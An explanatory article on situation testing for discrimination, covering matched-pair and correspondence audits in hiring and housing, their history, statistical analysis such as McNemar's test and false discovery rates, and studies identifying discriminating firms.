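# Situation Testing for Discrimination and Its Relation to Individual Fairness in Algorithms

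## What is situation testing?

Situation testing is a method for detecting discrimination. An investigator sends two applicants to the same employer, landlord or seller and compares how they are treated. The applicants are matched in everything that ought to matter but differ in one trait, such as race or sex. Researchers use it to measure how common discrimination is in a market, while civil rights groups and lawyers use it to gather evidence against a particular firm.

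*Testing to prove racial discrimination* (Alemu, 2000) describes a case from Hungary. In February 1999 a Romani university student, Lajos B., answered an advertisement for people to hand out leaflets. The company said it had a vacancy and had him fill in a form, but told him a few days later that the job had been filled. The Legal Defence Bureau for National and Ethnic Minorities, a civil rights organisation, then tested the company. On 29 April a Romani man telephoned about the work, and half an hour later a non-Romani man did the same. Both went to the office and filled in the form, but the company hired only the non-Romani man. A second pair applied on 4 May with the same result. The bureau then sent one more Romani applicant, knowing that work was available, and the company turned him down too.

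Lajos B. knew only that he had been rejected, which could have happened for many reasons. The pairs of testers showed how the company treated similar people who were not Romani. The bureau still thought the evidence about his rejection in February was too weak, and it sued instead on behalf of one of the Romani testers, who had actually been looking for work.

### The comparison behind the test

In situation testing, discrimination means treating a person worse than a similar person from another group. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, which is a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. The person who may have suffered discrimination is the complainant, and the person with whom a court or researcher compares them is the comparator. Álvarez and Ruggieri, in *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024), frame the question behind any discrimination claim roughly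 as whether the decision would have been the same if the complainant had belonged to the other group.

The European Union's race equality directive of 2000, which Zschirnt (2016) quotes in *Measuring Hiring Discrimination*, covers anyone who is treated worse than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation, so the other person can be hypothetical. The economist James Heckman, whom Zschirnt also cites, similarly defined discrimination as the causal effect found by "varying race but keeping all else constant". Nobody can run that experiment on a single person, because the same person cannot apply once as a white man and again as a black man. The practical substitute is a matched pair, meaning two applicants made equal in everything relevant except the signal of group membership.

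Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The nearest concept in US law is disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The nearest US concept is disparate impact. For example, a minimum height for warehouse staff would exclude more women than men even if the manager applied it to everyone.

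An ordinary matched pair tests for direct discrimination. If a man and a woman of equal height both apply to the warehouse, the height rule accepts or rejects both. The test shows no difference because matching the applicants on height removes the height gap through which the rule does harm.

Direct discrimination is hard to prove without a method like situation testing. Colin Brown and Pat Gay, who ran tests in Britain in the 1980s, argued that employers faced little risk of legal action because rejected applicants were very unlikely to know they had been discriminated against. Even applicants who suspect discrimination seldom have prima facie evidence (evidence strong enough to require an answer from the accused party), because the employer holds the other applications. A matched pair provides a comparator whose application and treatment the investigator can fully document, though courts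 differ in how much weight they give the result.

### In-person audits and correspondence tests

A situation test can use people or written applications. In an in-person audit, trained people called testers apply face to face or by telephone. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002) describes how organisers prepare a job test. They choose two testers, write equivalent work histories for them, and train them together to give equivalent answers in much the same manner. The testers approach the employer half an hour to an hour apart. Each fills in a detailed form straight after an interview, and anyone who receives an offer politely declines it.

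A correspondence test uses only written applications from invented people. Researchers write two letters or CVs, equal in qualifications and experience but worded differently enough that the employer does not notice the similarity. The name usually signals sex or ethnic origin, and a short paragraph can signal a disability. Because one letter might read better, researchers switch which group each letter represents from one vacancy to the next.

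Many employers fill unskilled jobs without a written application, so testing those jobs requires live testers. Live testers can also follow the process through to a job offer and record differences in treatment, such as a much shorter interview or the offer of a worse-paid post. But they are expensive to train and supervise, and no two people are quite alike, as critics have pointed out since the 1960s. Written applications are cheap and a sceptical reader can inspect them, but they measure only the employer's first response.

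It is uncertain how much discrimination a correspondence test misses by stopping at the initial stage. In the 1990s the International Labour Office (ILO) sponsored tests in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, mostly by telephone and then in person. Riach and Rich report that the initial stage accounted for nearly 90% of the discrimination recorded in each country except Germany, where it was about two-thirds. These figures are weak evidence that correspondence tests miss little, because the ILO's testers stopped as soon as an employer rejected one of them, so few pairs reached a joint interview. In the Dutch tests with men of Moroccan origin, the employer offered either man the job in only eight pairs, and all eight offers went to the majority tester alone.

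Researchers don't have to send both applications to the same person. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes e-mail studies in which each landlord receives one message with a randomly assigned name, and researchers compare average response rates across names. Landlords are less likely to notice this kind of test, but it needs a larger sample for the same precision. It also doesn't show whether one landlord treats two similar people differently, which is the comparison that makes situation testing persuasive.

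### Research tests and legal tests

An organisation that wants to know how often landlords in a country turn away black tenants needs a different test from one that wants to sue a landlord. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) describes this difference for US housing. Research testers apply one fixed procedure to a representative sample of advertisements, so that the results hold for the whole market. A group preparing a lawsuit documents a specific encounter and adapts its procedure to the case. Alemu, writing for such groups, recommends testing the same vacancy or flat repeatedly to find out whether a difference in treatment was isolated or part of a pattern.

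Researchers also keep their results out of court. In recent national studies for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, the contract barred using individual test results as evidence against a landlord or agent, although the department could use them to decide where to send enforcement testers next. European equality bodies, the public agencies that promote equal treatment, similarly separate research from legal testing. Verhaegh (2024) summarises a training event at which Austria's ombud presented rental tests under the heading of research and awareness-raising, while the Belgian agency Unia presented legal testing as a way to prove discrimination in housing and jobs.

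The terminology is inconsistent. Riach and Rich note that British researchers often use "situation tests" only for personal approaches, which Americans usually call "audit tests". Zschirnt uses "situation testing" for the whole family of methods, including written applications, and Bendick (2007), in *Situation Testing for Employment Discrimination in the United States of America*, applies it to more than 30 research studies as well as to legal action. Other authors, including lawyers and computer scientists, mean only the legal tool. The Macedonian Helsinki Committee (2014) introduces situation testing as a way to prove direct discrimination in court, but adds that researchers use it too. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, observes that the names vary by decade, discipline and country, and urges researchers to settle on "in-person audit" and "correspondence audit". The broad sense of "situation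 testing" is more useful because the design is the same in research and in legal action.

### From Manhattan and London to ten countries

Tests of hiring began in Britain in the 1960s, where histories of the method often start, but housing tests are older. Oh and Yinger traced them to the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan, a community group that worked with social scientists and had been testing restaurants since 1950. In November 1953 and March 1954, its black testers asked about flats at 27 estate agencies, and a white tester followed each with an identical request. The committee found discrimination at 22 of the agencies.

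Activists soon began using the technique to enforce anti-discrimination laws. New York City's ban on discrimination in private housing took effect in 1958. In August 1960, the local branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights organisation, used testers to help a black family after an agent told them a Brooklyn flat was no longer available. Over the next five days, white callers learned that it was still available. In Chicago in 1966, testers for the campaign that Martin Luther King had joined gathered enough evidence for 74 complaints against 16 brokers. The federal Fair Housing Act of 1968 gave private groups standing to sue, and testing spread quickly among them. In 1977, the federal housing department used the method for large-scale research, running 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas.

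According to Zschirnt, British researchers developed the method separately, to answer a different question. Britain's Race Relations Act of 1965 did not cover jobs or housing, and in 1966 the research institute Political and Economic Planning began studying how much discrimination occurred in the areas left out. It hired professional actors to work in groups of three: a black or Asian immigrant, a white immigrant from Hungary and a white Englishman. Including the Hungarian made it possible to separate the effect of colour from that of being foreign. In 30 of the job tests, the employer responded favourably to the black or Asian tester, the Englishman or both. In 27 of those, it responded favourably to the Englishman but not to the black or Asian tester. The Englishman was favoured over the Hungarian in 13 of 30. The institute deliberately included firms that immigrants had accused of discrimination,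 so these figures are not estimates for the whole labour market, but they do suggest that colour mattered more than foreign birth.

Parliament extended the Act to employment and housing in 1968. When the institute repeated its housing tests in 1973, net discrimination had fallen from about 60% in sales and rentals together to 12% in sales and 27% in rentals. Its researchers attributed the drop to the new law. In 1969, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke had carried out the first correspondence test, partly to answer the complaint that live testers are impossible to match. Researchers in France and the Netherlands adopted the British approach in the 1970s, and others in Canada and Australia followed in the 1980s.

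In 2002, Riach and Rich surveyed field experiments from ten countries over 35 years, covering markets for jobs, housing and goods. They recalculated the results of the hiring studies where they could, to make them comparable. They took the number of tests in which only the majority applicant succeeded, subtracted the number in which only the minority applicant did, and divided by the number in which at least one of them succeeded. Leaving out the tests in which both applicants were rejected makes the percentages larger, and not everyone accepts this choice.

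On that measure, Riach and Rich found discrimination against non-white applicants in every country where researchers had tested for it. They concluded that the net rate against black, Asian and Arab job applicants outside the United States had never been less than 25%. This somewhat overstates their results, since their own tables include lower figures, such as 17.8% for written applications from Surinamese men in the Netherlands. Rates for African-Americans were generally lower still. They suggested that decades of federal enforcement might be one reason, but noted that results also depend on which cities researchers test.

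Tests found sex discrimination against both women and men. In Atlanta in 1974, telephone tests found net discrimination of 43% against women who asked about male-dominated jobs and 65% against men who asked about female-dominated ones. Other experiments recorded prices instead of refusals. In Chicago in 1990, car dealers who had finished bargaining asked black men for about $1,100 more than white men for a new car, black women for $410 more and white women for $92 more. Evidence on age and disability was still sparse, and Riach and Rich knew of no test for religious discrimination.

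Computer scientists became interested in situation testing because they also wanted to detect discrimination in decisions, both in stored records and in working software. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) covers the work on stored records. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) points out that software audits remain closely connected to these older experiments. The matched pair also resembles a criterion that machine-learning researchers call individual fairness, under which an algorithm must treat similar people similarly.

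## How is a matched pair built, and how are the results counted?

A matched-pair test follows much the same steps whether the applicants are trained people or exist only on paper, and each step guards against a different error. The investigator chooses the vacancies or homes, writes the profiles, picks a signal of group membership, randomly decides which profile carries it and which applies first, submits the applications, records the replies and withdraws.

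### Choosing targets and writing profiles

Researchers usually apply to advertised vacancies, because an advertisement shows that the employer has a job to fill. Riach and Rich criticise two early American studies that sent unsolicited CVs to lists of possible employers. With no job on offer, the replies could not show how those firms hired. Drawing advertisements at random, or answering every one in a given occupation and area, stops researchers from picking firms they already suspect of discriminating.

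IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies* points out that firms that advertise openly may discriminate less than other employers, in which case the test understates discrimination in the whole market. The choice of occupations matters too. In a Swedish experiment that the article describes, the gap was much wider in low- and medium-skilled jobs than in high-skilled ones, so a study of either group alone would have been misleading. Researchers also calculate in advance how many vacancies they need to detect a gap of a given size.

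Researchers next create the profiles. In a paired test, these must be equivalent but not identical, because the employer would notice identical ones. To make them equivalent, the researchers have to judge what employers value. If they misjudge it, one CV will be slightly stronger than the other, and a later step has to deal with that. The profiles can be identical when each employer receives only one application.

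Investigators who use live testers must also decide which traits to match. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation that ran large American tests, paired testers of similar age, height and weight. Riach and Rich think this goes too far. They argue that investigators should match testers on whatever affects job performance, such as education, experience and motivation, and leave other typical differences between the groups in place. They consider an English and a Bengali tester of the same size an artificial pair. Their approach measures how employers treat typical members of a group, but an employer who simply prefers tall men could then appear to discriminate by race.

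### Signal, order and record

The employer has to notice the signal of group membership, which is usually a name. Some British researchers feared that employers would not recognise a West Indian applicant by name, so they added that he had finished his early schooling in Jamaica. In telephone tests in 1973, testers gave their names first and then spoke with an accent. A signal can also be too conspicuous. IZA World of Labor warns that employers may find it odd if an applicant announces a disability or encloses a photograph, and that oddness may itself affect the reply. Names can also convey social class as well as race. Age is especially difficult to test because an older applicant would normally have more work experience, so researchers cannot give both applicants equal experience and still make them look natural.

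The researchers then assign the signals to the two profiles at random or by strict alternation, so any advantage of the stronger CV cancels out over many vacancies. They can also check afterwards whether the choice of CV affected the replies.

The order of application also matters, since an employer may fill the job between the two approaches. Many researchers send each group first in half the tests. The British and ILO researchers always sent the minority tester first, so that a job filled in the meantime could count only against the majority tester. This avoids overstating discrimination against the minority but may hide some of it. The American housing study of 1977 sent black testers first to rental agents and white testers first to sales agents, so its sales results could overstate discrimination against black testers. Oh and Yinger note that the later national studies randomised the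 order.

Researchers send written applications within a couple of days of the advertisement. For every pair, they record one of four outcomes: both applicants succeeded, only the majority applicant did, only the minority applicant did, or neither did. Riach and Rich want these four counts published for each stage of hiring and each pair of testers, with unfinished tests listed separately, so sceptical readers can redo the calculations.

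Researchers also have to define success. An employer might refuse one tester an interview, then interview the other and turn him down. Heckman and Peter Siegelman counted only job offers, so they would record that both testers failed. Riach and Rich would record discrimination at the point where the treatment first differed. They have the better argument if the aim is to detect unequal treatment, because only the second tester had a chance at the job. Counting offers is more useful for estimating how many jobs a group loses.

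Withdrawing promptly from interviews and offers limits the time that the employer wastes on people who will never take the job.

### One application or two?

The two applicants in a pair apply to the same employer in the same week and compete against the same rivals. Anything they share affects both, so it cancels out when the researcher compares their results. When each employer receives only one application, these conditions differ between applicants and add noise to the comparison, so that design needs a larger sample.

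The single-application design is harder to detect, and it also lets researchers vary several traits at random across thousands of applications. If they vary years of experience as well as names, for instance, they can estimate how many extra years a minority applicant would need to make up for the name. But with only one reply per employer, they cannot sort employers into the four outcomes.

### Counting the pairs

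Suppose a researcher sends 200 matched pairs of applications, each to a different employer, with these invented results:

| | Minority applicant invited | Minority applicant not invited |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority applicant invited** | 40 | 30 |
| **Majority applicant not invited** | 14 | 116 |

Employers invited the majority applicant in 40 + 30 = 70 of the 200 pairs, a callback rate of 35%. They invited the minority applicant in 40 + 14 = 54 pairs, or 27%. The net gap is therefore 8 percentage points. Only the 44 discordant pairs contribute to this gap, which equals (30 − 14) / 200, because the 40 pairs in which both applicants succeeded add equally to both totals and the 116 in which neither did add nothing.

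To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher can use McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It starts from the assumption that employers have no preference between the groups. An employer who invites only one of the two applicants is then equally likely to pick either, as if by tossing a coin. With 44 such employers, one would expect about 22 to go each way. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

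(|30 − 14| − 1)² / (30 + 14) = 15² / 44 = 5.11

The denominator is 44 because the difference between the number of heads and tails in 44 fair coin tosses has a variance of 44. The researcher compares the result with the chi-squared distribution, which is a smooth curve, but the difference between two counts that add up to 44 can change only in steps of two. Subtracting 1, which is half a step, adjusts for this and is called a continuity correction.

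If employers had no preference, the statistic would exceed 3.84, the usual threshold for significance, about 5% of the time. It would be 5.11 or higher about 2.4% of the time, so the researcher would normally conclude that employers in this sample favoured the majority applicant.

The test uses only the discordant pairs because those are the only pairs in which the employer chose one applicant over the other. Adding 1,000 pairs in which both applicants failed would leave the statistic at 5.11 but shrink the net gap from 8 percentage points to 1.3.

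If a researcher ignored the pairing and compared 70 successes out of 200 with 54 out of 200, as if the applications had gone to 400 separate employers, the chi-squared value with the equivalent correction would be only 2.63, and the gap would no longer be significant. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent of one another, and the chi-squared curve is a poor guide when there are few discordant pairs. For small samples, Riach and Rich mention an exact binomial test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. With live testers, researchers should also check that different pairs of testers got similar results before combining them.

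In the Swedish experiment, researchers answered 1,552 job advertisements with two applications each, under the names Erik Johansson and Mohammed Said. Employers invited both applicants in 239 cases, only Johansson in 217, only Said in 66 and neither in 1,030. The callback rate was 29% for Johansson and 20% for Said. McNemar's statistic is 79.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

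### Pairs in which nobody succeeds

In the invented example, 84 of the 200 pairs had at least one success. If the researcher leaves out the other 116, the gap rises from 16 / 200, or 8%, to 16 / 84, or 19%, even though the employers' behaviour is the same. In the Swedish experiment, the same choice turns a gap of about 10% into one of 29%. The ratio of the two callback rates gives a third figure, with Johansson almost 50% more likely than Said to get an interview.

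Researchers disagree about whether the denominator should include tests in which both applicants were rejected. The Urban Institute counted a double rejection as equal treatment. The British institute Political and Economic Planning, the ILO, and Riach and Rich excluded it, because an employer may reject both applicants before race or sex comes into the decision, for example because the applications arrived late or because unemployment was high and hundreds of people had applied. The choice made a large difference to American results that Heckman published in 1998. In Chicago, 85.8% of the tests counted as equal treatment when double rejections were included, but both testers received an offer in only 11.2%.

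Riach and Rich defend their choice with an invented test of sex discrimination at two ages, with 100 pairs at each:

| Age | Only the man | Only the woman | Both | Neither | Gap without "neither" pairs | Gap over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25% | 20% |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 80 | 25% | 5% |

Employers who choose only one applicant prefer the man by two to one at both ages. Sex discrimination appears to fall sharply with age when all pairs are counted, but only because employers reject most 50-year-olds of either sex. The figure does not fall when the "neither" pairs are left out.

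That argument works if the question is how employers behave when they are willing to interview someone. An applicant may care more about how many interviews she loses to discrimination per application, and the other figure is better for that. In this example, a 25-year-old loses 20 interviews in every 100 applications because she is a woman, and a 50-year-old loses 5. Since both figures are useful and easy to confuse, a study should report all four counts.

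### The American housing study of 2012

Housing tests often need a different kind of count, because an agent can help both customers but help one of them more. The largest example is the fourth national study for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The Urban Institute carried it out in 2012, with more than 8,000 in-person tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Each test paired a white tester with a black, Hispanic or Asian one. The researchers first sampled metropolitan areas according to their minority populations and then sampled advertisements within them, from websites such as Craigslist and Zillow (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015, *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*).

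*Fair Housing Testing* (Aranda and Sewell, 2015) describes how the Urban Institute recruited and prepared testers for this study and others like it. Local organisations looked for candidates through community groups and student associations, and avoided words such as "testing" in their messages so that landlords would not hear of the project. They turned away anyone who worked in the housing industry or had close family who did. They matched testers by sex and age, and tried to pair people who were similarly outgoing or reserved.

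The testers attended a five-to-six-hour training session and then completed a full practice test. Before each real visit, a coordinator gave the tester an invented household, job, employer and income. Both testers in a pair could clearly afford the advertised home, and the minority tester always had a slightly higher income, so an agent could not cite money as a reason for treating that tester worse. They visited separately, in random order, and each wrote up the visit without talking to the other. A coordinator then went through the forms with each tester. According to HUD's *Raw Data Codebook*, reviewers could reject a test for protocol violations or fabrication.

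Testers tried to make an appointment, asked which homes were available and then asked to see them. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) found that agents rarely refused to meet minority testers, but told them about fewer homes and showed them fewer than they did equally qualified white testers. The table gives the shortfall for each group across all three steps combined.

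| Minority tester | Rentals mentioned | Rentals shown | Homes for sale mentioned | Homes for sale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Hispanic | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Asian | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |

Individual tests vary a good deal around these averages. According to NLIHC's *Minority Renters Face Discrimination in Housing Search* (2013), agents told the white tester about more homes than the black tester in 27.5% of tests, told the black tester about more in 18.5%, and treated them equally in 54%. Researchers call the 27.5% a gross measure of discrimination. The net measure subtracts the 18.5% from it, which leaves 9 percentage points.

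The gross measure is too high if some white testers did better by luck, for instance because an agent rented out a flat between the two visits. The net measure subtracts the tests that favoured the minority tester, which is meant to remove the effect of luck. But this subtracts too much if agents deliberately keep some homes, such as those in mostly black neighbourhoods, from white customers. Turner and colleagues therefore treat the net measure as a lower bound on discrimination.

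To check how much of the difference in treatment was luck, researchers in a 2002 pilot in two areas sent three testers to each agent, two of them of the same race. Any difference in how the agent treated those two could not be racial discrimination. Pitingolo and Ross report that the pilot gave no sign that the net measure was too low, and they think the evidence as a whole, though mixed, supports using it. The pilot covered only two areas, but its design addresses the problem of luck directly, which a larger sample of ordinary pairs would not.

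The study probably understates discrimination for other reasons too. The testers were clearly well qualified, and Turner and colleagues cite earlier research in which less secure applicants faced more discrimination. The tests also stopped before anyone applied for a lease or a mortgage. Finally, some minority testers were hard to identify as such, and agents gave worse treatment to those whose ethnicity coders found easier to recognise from their name, voice and photograph.

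Outright refusal has become much less common. In 30% of black–white rental tests in 1977, agents told only the white tester that the advertised flat was available, and the net gap was 19 points. By 2012 the share had fallen to 5% and the net gap to zero. The methods changed between the studies, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but the change in methods alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

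### Later national studies

HUD's *Short White Paper on Fair Housing*, from around the end of 2024, lists no nationwide study of race and ethnicity after 2012. HUD had instead funded trials of other methods, partly because of concerns that paired tests miss some discrimination. *Housing Discrimination Study Innovative Methodology Project* (Murdoch, Nisar and colleagues, 2025) looked at home appraisals, mortgage lending and landlords who don't advertise some of their homes. A paired test that starts from an advertisement cannot detect that last practice.

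Academic researchers later ran a national test using written enquiries. *Racial Discrimination and Housing Outcomes in the United States Rental Market* (Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins, 2021) reports the test, which covered the 50 largest rental markets in 2020. J-PAL's *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets* describes the procedure. Software sent three standard messages about each of 8,476 listings over three days, using a typically black name, a typically Hispanic name and a typically white name in random order. Property managers answered 60% of the messages from white names. The response rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for black names and 2.8 points lower for Hispanic names. In Chicago, the gap between black and white names was 20.2 points.

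The choice of names may be one reason these gaps differ from the results of the 2012 study, in which agents gave minority and white renters appointments about equally often. Christensen and colleagues chose names that Americans strongly associate with one group, while the 2012 testers varied in how recognisable their race or ethnicity was. In 2012, Black and Asian renters whom coders could identify by name and speech were more likely to be refused an appointment than those who passed for white.

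The researchers also found out who eventually rented the homes. Where a manager had ignored the black or Hispanic enquirer, the next tenant was 17.3% less likely to be black or Hispanic. Most correspondence tests end with the reply, so they don't show whether being ignored affects who gets the home. This result suggests that it often does, although neighbourhoods where managers ignore minority enquirers may attract fewer minority applicants anyway.

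## Can the results show that a particular employer discriminates?

Suppose an employer has no preference between two groups and invites each applicant to interview with 25% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it invites the majority applicant in a pair but not the minority one is 0.25 × 0.75, or 18.75%. The reverse is just as likely. Unbiased employers like this one would therefore invite only one applicant in 37.5% of pairs, and half of those pairs would look like discrimination against the minority applicant.

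The suspicion one such result deserves also depends on how likely a discriminating employer would be to produce it. Suppose that 20 of 100 employers never invite minority applicants but invite 25% of majority applicants, while the other 80 invite 25% of both groups. If each employer receives one pair of applications, about 5 of the 20 discriminators and 15 of the 80 unbiased employers will invite only the majority applicant. An employer that invites only the majority applicant therefore has a 25% chance of being a discriminator, compared with 20% before the test.

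### Repeating the test

An unbiased employer would favour the majority applicant in three pairs out of three only 0.66% of the time. Such a result is strong evidence against chance if the investigator had a reason to test this employer, such as a complaint. It is weaker evidence if the investigator tested 1,000 employers and picked the worst, because six or seven unbiased ones would be expected to produce the same result.

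These calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if an employer's answers are independent, and often they are not. Suppose half the vacancies have already been filled, and employers with open ones invite 50% of applicants. The average is still 25%, but the two applicants in a pair now tend to succeed or fail together, so an unbiased employer invites only the majority applicant 12.5% of the time. In the example above, 10 unbiased employers would then do so instead of 15, and an employer who invited only the majority applicant would have a one in three chance of being a discriminator. This correlation makes a single pair more informative, because the majority applicant's success shows that the job was open.

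Other kinds of correlation make repetition less useful. If the minority tester always applies second to employers who invite the first suitable applicant, or if the same two testers go every time and one interviews better, ten tests can repeat the same error. Varying the order, the CVs and the testers guards against this. But if all the tests concern one vacancy, they may all reach the same recruiter, and the investigator then learns little about the rest of the firm.

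### Thousands of applications across a market

Most research avoids the problem by making no claim about individual employers. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's (2004) experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, they answered 1,300 job advertisements in the *Boston Globe* and the *Chicago Tribune* with about 5,000 invented CVs from July 2001 to May 2002. They randomly gave each CV a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or a black-sounding one, such as Lakisha Washington.

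Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names (figures repeated in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, 2021). White names therefore received about 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The gap was similar across occupations, industries and sizes of employer, and a better CV increased callbacks more for white names than for black ones.

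With about 2,500 applications in each group, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. But each employer typically received only four CVs, and fewer than one in ten CVs led to a callback. Most employers therefore called nobody, so there was no difference in how they treated the two groups. The experiment is good evidence of discrimination in the Boston and Chicago job markets, but it could not identify which employers were responsible.

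### Using the market to judge one employer

Kline and Walters (2019) showed in *Audits as Evidence* that the market results can still help in judging a single employer. They treated Bertrand and Mullainathan's study as many small experiments, one for each job, and used them together to estimate how common discrimination was.

Take an employer that received two white and two black applications and called back only the two white applicants. If race made no difference, any two of the four applicants would be equally likely to get the two callbacks, and there are six possible pairs, so the chance of this result is 1/6. Kline and Walters estimated that at most 56% of the jobs with two callbacks were free of discrimination. In 34% of the jobs with two callbacks, both went to the white applicants. Bayes' rule, which combines the prior probability with the new evidence, then gives the highest possible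 probability that such an employer is not discriminating:

(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

On these estimates, at least 73% of the employers with this pattern discriminate. In a later experiment with recent graduates, the same method gave a lower bound of 85%. But when Kline and Walters fitted a more detailed model to the data on graduates, they estimated the probability that such an employer discriminates at 62%, or 80% if the two white applicants had the weaker CVs. An accusation against one employer based on four applications would therefore depend partly on the choice of model.

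The method assumes that each employer applies a stable rule to each application separately. This would not hold for employers who stop after the first suitable candidate, but Kline and Walters tested the assumption and found that it fitted the data well.

Sending more applications per job would make individual accusations safer but would still miss most discriminators. In the detailed model, 17% of employers discriminate by race. Kline and Walters calculated that ten applications per job would identify 7% to 10% of them while falsely accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. Among 1,000 employers, that means catching at least 12 of the 170 discriminators and wrongly accusing one or two of the other 830. An investigator who instead accused every employer whose result was significant at the 1% level would make many more accusations, and most would be wrong.

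*Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020), a later version of the work, reported little discrimination in most jobs and heavy discrimination in a few. An average gap describes neither kind of job well, so it is worth identifying individual employers.

### An experiment on 108 large firms

Researchers can test an employer far more times if it advertises jobs all over the country than if it has a single vacancy. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) tested such employers in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They started with the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, and chose 108 firms that regularly advertised entry-level jobs in many places. They aimed to sample 125 vacancies at each firm, each in a different county, so that the same manager was unlikely to handle two of them.

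Between October 2019 and April 2021, with a break of several months because of the pandemic, the researchers sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Most jobs received eight applications, in four pairs sent a day or two apart. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black name. The researchers also randomly varied the applicants' sex, age, schooling and work history, and recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

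Employers contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the black applicants. After adjusting for the other characteristics, the researchers estimated a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for black applicants.

They then estimated how much the true gap varied between firms. Even if every firm had the same true gap, the measured gaps would differ by chance, so the measured gaps vary more than the true ones. They estimated the variance due to chance from the differences between jobs within each firm, and subtracted it from the variance between firms. This left a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that black applicants lost, and the fifth that discriminated least accounted for under 5%.

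The differences between firms also persisted over time. Kline and colleagues used the first three rounds of applications to predict each firm's gap in the last two. These predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the true later gaps. If the differences had been due to luck or a few local managers, the early results would have predicted the later ones poorly.

### Identifying likely discriminators

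Even with up to 1,000 applications per firm, the individual estimates are imprecise. The largest gap among the firms the researchers flagged was 9.5 points, with a standard error of 2.0. The gap at a clothing retailer was 7.3 points, with a standard error of 2.5.

To improve such estimates, the researchers used empirical Bayes methods, which estimate how gaps are distributed across all the firms and then use that distribution to adjust each firm's estimate. Very large gaps are rare, so an imprecise estimate of one is probably too high. The adjustment lowered the 9.5-point estimate only to 8.4 points, but it lowered the retailer's less precise 7.3-point estimate to 4.5.

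To test whether each firm discriminates at all, the researchers calculated a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one they measured if the firm did not discriminate against black applicants. It was below 5% for 31 firms. But 108 tests of unbiased firms would produce about five p-values that low by chance, so some of the 31 might not discriminate.

The researchers therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of firms on a list that are there by mistake. The first of two steps is to estimate how many firms do not discriminate. The p-values of unbiased firms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of discriminating firms cluster near 0, so nearly all the high p-values should come from unbiased firms. The formula in the paper implies that 19 firms had p-values above 0.55. If those 19 represent the top 45% of an even spread, there are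 about 42 unbiased firms, or 39% of the 108. This is an upper limit, because some of the 19 may discriminate a little.

The second step is to choose a cut-off and calculate how many of those 42 firms would fall below it by chance. With a cut-off of 0.0257, the expected number is 42 × 0.0257, or about 1.1. Since 23 firms fell below that cut-off, the false discovery rate is 1.1 / 23, or just under 5%. Kline and colleagues concluded that 23 firms discriminated against black applicants, though they expected at most about one of them to be innocent. Six of the eight car dealers and car-service firms in the experiment were among the 23.

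The 5% applies to the list as a whole. The evidence against the first firm is overwhelming, while the last firm had a gap of 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.4, which would be a borderline result on its own. The length of the list also depends on the assumptions. A more cautious estimate of the number of unbiased firms shortens it from 23 firms to 20, and a test that looks for discrimination in either direction shortens it to 8. Kline and colleagues had some justification for testing in one direction, since they found no evidence that any firm preferred black applicants, but the list of 8 is still a safer basis for public accusations than the list of 23.

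A place on the list also does not mean that every branch discriminates. The researchers calculated from the variation between jobs that at least 20% of the vacancies at the 23 firms involved discrimination. That is enough to suggest a pattern extending well beyond one bad manager, but a rejected applicant could not infer from it that the particular store they applied to had discriminated. The software that firms use to process applications is an unlikely cause. The gaps varied little between the outside companies that supplied it, and Kline told TechTarget, in *White-sounding names have edge in hiring, bias study says*, that automated screens were "extremely unlikely" to be using names.

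*Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (October 2026) reanalysed the data from the point of view of an official who audits a firm only if its expected gap is large enough to justify the cost. The standard empirical Bayes rule selected 35 firms. Only 17 of them could be placed with confidence on the list the official would draw up if the true distribution of gaps were known. An earlier statistical method could confidently place only 6.

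### Grading the firms and publishing their names

The 2022 paper did not name the firms. In a 2023 draft of their next paper, *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters promised to name them after peer review, and the April 2024 version named them.

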